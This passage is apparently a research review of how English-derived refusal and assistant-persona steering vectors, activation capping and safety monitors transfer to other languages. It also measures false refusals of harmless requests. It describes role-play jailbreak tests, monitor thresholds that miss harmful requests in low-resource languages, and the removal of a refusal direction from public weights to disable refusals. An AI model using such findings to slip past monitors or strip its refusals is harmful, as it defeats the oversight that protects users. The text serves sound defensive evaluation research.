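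The English axis computed from only 30 roles and 50 questions is close to the published axis from the full set, with a cosine similarity of 0.964.

The other languages' axes are much less similar to the English axis. At layer 32, their cosine similarity with it ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The table groups the languages by their share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text.

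| Resource tier | Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine with English axis | Answers that fully play the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| Medium | 0.1–1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Low | under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

In Qwen, the correlation between a language's share of web pages and its cosine similarity with English is 0.774. The correlation is 0.834 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.482 in Llama 3.3 70B, so the trend appears in all three models but varies in strength. The order of the tiers is the same at every layer of Qwen, though the gaps between them narrow in later layers.

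The axes still have some associated words in common. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. For 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the axis was "recommendations" or "policies". For Swahili it was "subsidies". The researchers suggest that the model may have learned somewhat different assistants because descriptions of AI systems in its training text differ between languages, or because developers gave it different amounts of conversational training in each language. Testing either explanation would require the training data.

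Leaving out Chinese, the non-English axes are on average slightly closer to one another (mean cosine 0.785) than to the English axis (about 0.75, as implied by the figures above). Harmfulness vectors in Sarvam-30B showed the same pattern. English is therefore not at the centre of the group, and an axis averaged over several languages might be a better choice for a new language than the English one.

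### How much of the gap is noise?

Noise in the Swahili axis would lower its cosine with the English one even if the true directions were identical. Repeating the extraction measures this noise. Two independently extracted English axes have a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili ones 0.886.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but they do not correct for it. The correction is simple arithmetic from their figures. If r is the cosine between an extracted axis and the true one, and the errors in two runs are independent, the cosine between the runs is r × r. So r = √0.969 = 0.984 in English and √0.886 = 0.941 in Swahili. The observed cosine between the languages is the true cosine multiplied by both of these values:

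true cosine = 0.378 ÷ (0.984 × 0.941) ≈ 0.41

Noise of this kind therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the gap between 0.378 and 1. For noise to explain the whole gap, the agreement between the two Swahili runs would have had to be only about 0.15.

The correction removes only errors that change from run to run. A mistranslated instruction would affect both Swahili runs in the same way, and so would a judge that misunderstands Swahili. No native speakers checked the translations. The researchers did test several other explanations:

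- **The judge's selection.** Low-resource axes rest on fewer answers, because fewer passed the judge. Using all answers instead left the correlation with web share unchanged at 0.774.
- **Similarity to English.** Languages with vocabulary closer to English had more similar axes, but this effect was no longer significant once the researchers took web share into account.
- **Tokenization.** Languages whose text splits into more tokens had less similar axes. This remained significant alongside web share, and the two had effects of comparable size.

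Tokenization may be a large part of the explanation, because the method averages over all tokens of an answer, and fragments of words may carry little information about who is speaking.

The measured similarity between languages also depends on the extraction method. Yoo and colleagues also computed an assistant vector with Chen and colleagues' method, contrasting the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis. The mean cosine with the English vector rose considerably, to 0.918 for high-resource languages, 0.860 for medium-resource ones and 0.713 for low-resource ones. The order of the tiers stayed the same.

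They then compared each language's new vector with the original axes:

| Resource tier | Cosine with the same language's axis | Cosine with the English axis |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| Medium | 0.737 | 0.687 |
| Low | 0.596 | 0.604 |

In low-resource languages, two methods of extracting the assistant's direction from the same language produce vectors that agree no better than vectors from different languages do. The second method's vector is even marginally closer to the English axis than to the language's own axis. Both axes may be imperfect estimates of whatever controls the persona, so the angle between them is not necessarily the English axis's error.

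### The length of the axis and the starting point

Like the sentiment vectors, the axes differ in length across languages. Their length has a correlation of 0.904 with web share, so the default assistant and the played roles are further apart in languages with more text. This is partly because activations are longer in those languages, but the correlation is still 0.820 after dividing by the average activation length.

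The activation lengths range from 123.2 in Greek to 183.8 in Chinese, a factor of 1.5. If other models are similar, scaling a push to the activation length would offset only part of the fivefold difference between the sentiment vectors in Gemma-3.

The model's default state also lies nearer the role-playing end of the English axis in lower-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues propose that a smaller shift is therefore enough to make the model play a harmful character in these languages. The average distance from the default state to harmful answers along this axis, as a fraction of activation length, was 0.080 in high-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource ones.

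But the choice of the English axis could produce this difference by itself. If the model moves 10 units along the Swahili axis, and that axis has a cosine of 0.378 with the English one, it moves only 3.8 units along the English axis. The mean cosine for low-resource languages is 68% of that for high-resource ones, and the measured distance is 71% of the high-resource distance. Only eight languages contributed to the distances, so the two percentages come from different sets of languages and their similarity may be a coincidence. Measuring the distance along each language's own axis would show whether the choice of axis explains the difference.

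### The Chinese exception

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text among the 31 languages, but its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its mean cosine with the other non-English axes is lower still, at 0.509.

A weak representation can't be the reason, because the Chinese axis is the longest, at 28.25 against 23.17 for English, and the default state in Chinese is closer to the English assistant than the default state in any other language. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so the model has probably seen even more Chinese text than the language's share of the web suggests.

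Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant has an additional component in Chinese. Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, even when they have learned the facts, and training them to do so may have produced an assistant more focused on following rules. The Jacobian lens associates the word "adherence" with the Chinese axis, but this is weak evidence, because it also associates the axis with several sexual terms that have no obvious connection with assistants. Extracting the Chinese axis from another developer's multilingual model would be a better test.

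Whatever its cause, the exception shows that a cosine can be low for different reasons. The model's assistant persona may be faint or badly measured in Swahili, while its Chinese persona seems to be distinct from the English one. More Swahili examples might bring the Swahili axis closer to the English axis, but more Chinese examples probably wouldn't bring the Chinese axis closer.

### A small difference in behaviour

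To test whether direction matters in practice, Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B in Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. In each language, they gave it 315 harmful requests with a role-play jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. They added either the English axis or the language's own, scaling the added vector to the typical activation length in that language. A judge model then identified the answers that gave clear, useful help with the request.

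Without steering, the rate of harmful assistance was 0.511. Steering towards the assistant at α = 0.75 lowered it to 0.229, and steering away from it at α = −0.5 raised it to 0.577. The paper does not specify which axis these two figures are for, but the choice of axis made little difference:

- **Away from the assistant**, the own-language axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than the English one, averaged over the negative values of α. This difference was highly significant.
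- **Towards the assistant**, the own-language axis left less harmful assistance at every strength, but the difference was significant only at α = 0.25, where it was 1.8 points.

A difference of two points matters more when the whole effect is small. Strong steering towards the assistant lowers the rate by about 28 points, so if the English axis fell two points short, the transfer ratio would be about 26 ÷ 28 = 0.93. Steering away from the assistant raises the rate by only 6.6 points at α = −0.5, so a shortfall of 2.1 points would give a ratio of about 0.68. These figures are rough because the 2.1 points are an average over several strengths, but they suggest that the English axis is a good substitute when reinforcing the assistant and a less good one when weakening it.

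The loss may have been smaller than cosines as low as 0.378 would suggest partly because the push was very large. If α is a fraction of the activation length, as the scaling implies, then α = 0.75 gives a push of at least 0.75 × 123.2 = 92. With a cosine of 0.378, about 35 of this lies along the Swahili axis, which is more than the full distance between the default assistant and the played roles in any of the 31 languages. At α = 0.25, only about 12 lies along the Swahili axis, and this is the strength at which the effects of the English and Swahili axes differed significantly.

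The differences between the axes may also have little to do with harmful assistance. Suppose activations have three dimensions and only the first controls harmful assistance. If the unit-length axes are (0.6, 0.8, 0) in English and (0.6, 0, 0.8) in Swahili, their cosine is only 0.36, but both move the activation by 0.6 in the first dimension, so the transfer ratio is 1. The second and third dimensions might reflect how an assistant phrases things in each language. This explanation is consistent with the early persona vectors in OLMo-3, which steered the finished model despite a cosine of 0.3, and with the finding that a low-resource language's own axis is no closer to its persona vector than the English axis is.

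Averaging over nine languages could hide a bigger difference in some of them. For example, a gap of 19 points in Swahili and none in the other languages would also average 2.1 points. In Chinese, the model gave no fully harmful answers before steering, so neither axis could have lowered the rate there. Comparing each language's result with the cosine similarity between its axis and the English one would show whether the English axis loses more of its effect where the two axes differ more.

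Finally, harmful assistance is an indirect measure of persona. Steering by three quarters of the activation length may garble answers, and an answer too garbled to be useful counts as harmless. If both axes reduced harmful assistance partly in this way, they would appear to work equally well for a reason unrelated to the assistant persona. The judge also rated how garbled the answers were, so one could compare the two axes on fluent answers alone.

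### Personality in the weights

Personality traits trained in English have also carried over to Korean and Chinese models through changes to the models' weights, the fixed numbers that determine how a model computes its activations. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on English dialogues written to show a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get a personality vector for each level of each trait.

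They then added these vectors to Korean and Chinese models built from the same Llama model. For Korean, the merged weights were

θ′ = θ_base + 0.6 × (θ_Korean − θ_base) + 1.4 × personality vector

where θ_base is the original Llama model. Before merging, they randomly dropped some of the changes and enlarged the rest, which reduces interference between the two sets. The merged models answered a personality questionnaire in the form of an interview, and GPT scored their answers from 1 to 5. The first row below shows the copies of the original model after ordinary training on the dialogues.

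| Model | Extraversion before | With high extraversion | With low extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

The vector for high extraversion worked nearly as well in the Korean and Chinese models as in the original, but the vector for low extraversion had almost no effect in either. The Chinese model's extraversion was already fairly low, but the Korean model's could have fallen much further. Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture underlying traits rather than English wording. The results for high extraversion support this conclusion better than those for low extraversion.

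Changing the weights has an advantage over steering because its effect can depend on the input. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text, while changed weights can shift activations differently for a Korean sentence than for an English one, and the shift can build up across all layers. The change is harder to undo, though, because one has to restore the old weights instead of setting α to zero. The experiment did not test whether vectors trained on Korean or Chinese dialogues would have made the models more introverted where the English ones failed.

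## Using an English-derived vector as a safeguard

A developer with safety data only in English could use it to extract one refusal vector, apply that vector whenever the model runs, and hope that it protects users in every language. This would take little data or computing power. Faruna needed only 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests, changed no model weights, and ran the smaller models on a single consumer graphics card. Stein, Meier and colleagues (2026) explore the same idea in *BabelSteering*. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, by Yoo, Rozen and Harris, cites that work as evidence that English refusal directions can increase refusal of harmful requests across languages.

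Besides increasing refusals, a safeguard has to let harmless requests through and leave the model able to answer them.

### A trial in six languages

Faruna used activation capping, which raised activations along the English refusal vector to a threshold α whenever they fell below it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, α = 70. The test used 100 harmful requests per language (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones.

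| Language | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | Harmful requests refused, steered | Harmless requests refused, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

The steered model refused harmful requests clearly more often than harmless ones only in Igala and Igbo. In Hausa and Swahili it refused both at almost the same rate, so the vector did not work as a safeguard in those languages. Faruna's summary puts false refusals in Qwen and Mistral below 8%, but that figure covers only selected results and omits four of the six languages above.

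Faruna also argues that steering can't cause widespread false refusals if it barely changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and proposes a limit of 1 on the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). The Hausa results contradict this, because the model refused half of the harmless requests at a divergence of only 0.49. With the ordinary vector, Llama-3-8B refused 96% to 100% of harmless requests. Faruna recommends a vector from a single sparse-autoencoder feature for this model instead, but relies on the divergence to rule out false refusals and did not measure them. Some of the figures for the ordinary vector in this model are also inconsistent. For example, Faruna reports that refusals of harmful requests in Arabic rose by 21 points from 90%, which would put them above 100%.

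The largest gains were in Llama-3.1-70B, where refusal rates in Yoruba and Igala rose by 100 percentage points. A manual check found that 92% of the responses flagged as refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala were genuine refusals. But Faruna did not test this model on harmless requests, so it could have been refusing everything.

Faruna used MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether steering damaged other abilities. Accuracy fell by less than a point, but the test used α = 2 for Mistral and at most 40 for Qwen, while the largest gains in refusal came at 25 for Mistral and 70 for Qwen. An English test also can't show whether steering damages the model's Hausa.

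Faruna suggests using an English vector in languages where the unsteered model refuses between 10% and 65% of harmful requests. In Qwen, this rule would exclude Hausa and Igala, which had the largest gains, and include Arabic, where refusals fell. The fall in Arabic is odd because capping can only push activations towards refusal. Perhaps the scoring missed some refusals, or the push disturbed something else in the model.

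### Thresholds that fit only English

A rule with a threshold can carry over to a new language only if the direction is similar in that language and the activations start from a similar position along it.

For activation capping on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the positions in their calibration runs. Yoo and colleagues found that, in the layers where capping works best, the ordinary assistant state of Qwen3-32B lies above this threshold in English, so capping doesn't change it. In all 30 other languages it lies below the threshold, and usually further below in languages with less web text. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in all of those languages, and most in those with the least web text.

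The cap would also stop being selective. If the threshold is 3, and the Swahili activations lie at 1 for the ordinary assistant and at −2 for a harmful character, the rule moves both to 3. This may still suppress the harmful character, but it also interferes with every harmless answer. Yoo and colleagues compared average positions and did not run a capped model in these languages, so the effect on the answers is unknown.

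The same problem affects monitors, which measure activations without changing them and raise an alarm at a fixed value. For example, a hypothetical monitor scores requests along a harmfulness direction and raises an alarm above 5. In each language, the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Language | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
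|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| A | −2 | 4 | 69% | almost none |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0.6% | 31% |

The direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones well in all three languages. Even in A and B, a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one 98% of the time. But the alarm misses most harmful requests in A and flags almost a third of harmless ones in B. Moving its threshold to 1 in A and 7 in B would reduce both kinds of error to about 7%.

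Language A resembles the low-resource languages studied by Aziz and colleagues, in which harmful requests scored lower on average. Oppong and colleagues found another example in Swahili. Their harmful-minus-harmless vector for Swahili in Llama was the only one that clearly resembled its English counterpart, but the Swahili activations themselves had negative positions along the English direction, so a monitor with a positive threshold would have missed them. Oppong and colleagues' English-trained classifiers were also highly accurate in English but often gave harmful Hausa and Twi requests a low probability of being unsafe.

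A monitor for persona drift would tend to raise false alarms instead. If it triggered whenever the model fell below the English threshold on the Assistant Axis, ordinary conversations in the other 30 languages would, on average, trigger it.

Resetting a threshold needs less data than finding a new direction. It can be done with harmless text alone, by choosing the value that flags an acceptable share of that text. In language A, a threshold of about 1.3 flags 5% of harmless requests and misses 9% of harmful ones. The harmless text should include requests that look harmful, since these may score much higher than ordinary ones. The monitor also has to identify the language before choosing a threshold, which is difficult if a user mixes two languages in one prompt.

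### Testing a vector in a new language

A developer who wants to use an English vector in, for example, Hausa could test it in this order:

1. Extract a Hausa vector and test both vectors on the same Hausa prompts. The comparison gives the transfer ratio. If the model seldom refuses in Hausa, the Hausa vector will be noisy, and a vector pooled from several high-resource languages is a useful third candidate.
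2. Add a random vector of the same length at the same layer. Any large push can disturb a model, and only the effect beyond the random vector's is evidence for the refusal direction. Yoo and colleagues included such a control alongside the English and own-language axes.
3. Choose the layer and α again on Hausa prompts that are not in the final test. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) separates these stages by trying layers and strengths on a validation set and applying the best combination to a test set. Results with the original English settings are still worth reporting, because they show what users would get without any tuning in Hausa.
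4. Test harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that look harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduces MORBench, a multilingual benchmark of such requests. Its creators rewrite toxic prompts into harmless ones and select those closest to the boundary at which models start refusing.
5. Record the language and coherence of every reply separately from whether it is a refusal. A reply in English may still protect against a harmful request, but it is a poor answer to a harmless one from someone who reads only Hausa.
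6. Ask native speakers to review the prompts and a sample of replies, without telling them which vector produced each reply.
7. Report the results for each language separately.

The last step matters because an average can hide high compliance in one language. Suppose steering lowers compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 1% in nine languages and from 90% to 45% in a tenth. Average compliance falls from 18% to 5.4%, even though the model still answers almost half of the harmful requests in the tenth language.

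### How many prompts are enough

Even a perfect judge gives only an estimate, because another set of prompts would produce a slightly different rate. For a measured rate p on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With the 572 requests in PolyRefuse and a compliance rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way. With the 315 requests that Yoo and colleagues used in each language and a rate of 50%, it is about 5.5 points. They could detect an average difference of 2.1 points between the English and own-language axes because they combined nine languages and several steering strengths. A difference of that size in Swahili alone could easily be due to chance.

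Tests for false refusals are often much smaller. Faruna's 6% in Igala is three refusals out of 50 harmless requests, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. Even zero refusals out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A vector can therefore pass such a test and still make the model refuse a noticeable share of harmless requests.

When researchers test two vectors on the same prompts, they can compare them more precisely by looking only at the prompts where the results differ. Suppose the model answers 40 of 572 harmful requests with the English vector and 25 with the Hausa vector, including 15 that it answers with both. The results differ on 35 requests, and the Hausa vector does better on 25 of these. Its overall advantage is 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.0. If researchers had tested the vectors on different sets of 572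 requests, the margin would have been about 2.7, making the same difference inconclusive.

More prompts reduce only this kind of error. A judge that misreads Hausa will misread 5,000 replies as consistently as 500.

### Errors from translation and judging

Most studies translate their test requests from English, and a bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the translated request is meaningless, the model may give a harmless reply. A judge that scores harm will rate that reply as safe, while one that scores only refusal will count it as compliance, even though there was no harm for a vector to prevent.

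This problem affects *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which compares ten models in 78 low-resource languages. When requests that the models had handled safely in English were translated, the answers were unsafe in 21.9% to 44.4% of cases, depending on the model. Results were much worse in some language families than in others, but degenerate translations may partly explain the difference. Nine of the ten models also changed rank between three scoring methods meant to estimate the same quantity from the same replies. A developer should therefore compare steered and unsteered versions of one model under one scoring method, and give little weight to its rank among other models.

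Severe mistranslations can distort safety results even when the average translation score is good. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Overall translation quality had little correlation with how much less safe a prompt was in another language than its general difficulty would predict, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. It therefore makes sense for reviewers with little time to start with the prompts that give the most surprising results. English is also not always the safe baseline, since 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

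An accurate translation can also sound unnatural because it may keep the structure of the English sentence, which would help an English vector. Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations into Hausa and Twi usually had a stronger component along the English refusal direction than locally phrased versions did. In Amharic in Qwen2.5, the local phrasing had the stronger component. These differences were small compared with the loss from English, but translated prompts can still overstate or understate transfer.

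Translating replies back into English, as Wang and colleagues did, introduces other errors. A translation program may turn broken Hausa into fluent English, which hides the damage steering caused. Translation also hides whether the model replied in Hausa or in English.

A judge that reads the original reply avoids these errors but may be less accurate in that language. Suppose it detects only 70% of refusals in Hausa and misclassifies 5% of other replies as refusals. If steering raises the true refusal rate from 20% to 80%, the measured rate rises from 18% to 57%, or 39 points instead of 60. The transfer ratio would not change, because the measured effects of the English and Hausa vectors shrink by the same factor. But if the English vector makes the model refuse in English, the judge will detect those refusals more easily, and the English vector will look more effective than it is.

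Incoherent text is the most misleading error because it increases with steering strength. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests, and strong steering turns 40 of those answers into gibberish without producing any refusals. If the judge checks only for harmful help, compliance will appear to have halved. The same steering would also ruin many harmless answers, so the apparent safeguard comes from damaging the model. Counting refusals, intelligible answers and unintelligible text separately reveals this. Expressions of uncertainty about the language also need their own category, since they made up most of the supposed refusals that Faruna checked in the smaller models.

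### Harms that depend on local law and custom

Even well-translated English requests leave out harms that people define differently elsewhere. For example, a pamphlet denying the Holocaust is illegal in Germany but not in the United States. An English refusal vector might still make a model refuse to write it, since the vector seems to encode a general tendency to refuse, but it can't give the model the information that German law treats this pamphlet differently from other false history.

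In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such cases. They used a language model to extract safety rules, in the original languages, from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. For each rule, they generated requests that violate it, along with closely matched requests that do not. They then reworded the violating requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with local institutional details, and wrote acceptable requests that mention restricted subjects for a legitimate purpose. The benchmark has 51,000 items in 13 language settings, and none of them are machine translations.

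The matched pairs make it a good test for an English vector. If steering raises refusals from 30% to 60% on requests that break a rule, and from 5% to 35% on their acceptable counterparts, the vector has made the model more cautious without making it better at applying the rule.

However, BabelSafe provides little evidence about low-resource languages. It covers Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and several European languages, but not Hausa, Swahili or Javanese. Its labels are also uncertain. Five language models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two vectors' scores could reflect disagreement over what counts as a violation.

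Local rules may be easier to enforce with a separate guard model that reads requests and replies. Zhao and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters that takes written rules and identifies which ones a text breaks. A developer can change these rules by editing text, but would need new examples to change a steering vector. On BabelSafe, the model scored better than 11 other guard models on a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it was the only one trained on BabelSafe's training data.

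### Changing the model instead

Other methods change the model's weights, and most of them need some data in the languages they are meant to protect. *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues) locates the attention heads most responsible for harmful content in each language and adjusts only those. It reports large reductions in policy violations without a loss of general performance, even in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a way to edit only a sparse set of "safety neurons", without further training. Such edits can treat each language differently, whereas steering with an English vector adds the same direction in every language.

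Training can also try to remove the mismatch between languages that weakens an English vector. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that encourages a model's representation vectors in different languages to point the same way. This is meant to extend safety training to many languages at once, without large amounts of high-quality safety data in each. If it works, it should also make English steering vectors transfer better, because they would point closer to the corresponding directions in other languages. But vectors that point the same way can still have different lengths and starting points, so a fixed threshold might still fail.

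Evidence is mixed on whether training needs data from the target languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training only on high-resource languages consistently did worse than a method that also used other languages. But for Gemma-2-9B, attacks succeeded only 1.16% of the time after high-resource training, so adding other languages could have lowered that rate by at most 1.16 points on that benchmark. Krasnodębska and colleagues found a gap of about 18 points for Slovenian in their 70-billion-parameter model, but little difference in their 8-billion-parameter one.

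These studies used different models, languages and attacks, so their results don't show which method is best. A fair comparison would test an English vector, an own-language vector and at least one kind of retraining on the same model, with each method adjusted to refuse the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise, the method that refuses most indiscriminately would tend to score best.

### The case for and against relying on the vector

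The strongest argument for an English vector is that it can provide some protection where there would otherwise be none. Extracting it requires no examples from the target language, and a developer can add it within hours of discovering a problem and stop applying it at any time, because the model's weights stay the same. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that an English vector prevented about half of the harmful answers even in Bashkir and Tajik.

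But the other half still got through, and people looking for harmful help can choose which language to ask in. They can also use jailbreaks, which Faruna did not test. A vector that stops direct requests may be much less effective against a prompt written to get around refusals.

Steering for other purposes can also weaken safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that vectors made with the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, especially simple ones based on templates. A developer who adds a vector for a friendlier tone should therefore repeat the refusal tests in every supported language, since a side effect that is harmless in English may matter in a language where refusal is already weak. *SteeringSafety* (2025) is a benchmark for studying how steering affects several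 aspects of safety.

The refusal vector is also a risk if the model's weights are public, because removing its direction disables refusals in many languages at once. Withholding the vector would help little, since anyone with the weights can extract it from a few hundred English requests.

Finally, using an English vector saves data mainly for developers who don't test it in the target language. Faruna extracted the vector from 150 English requests, but checking that it works in Hausa takes several hundred harmful and harmless Hausa requests, along with people who can read the replies. With that much data, a developer could set a Hausa threshold, choose a suitable α and extract a Hausa vector for comparison.
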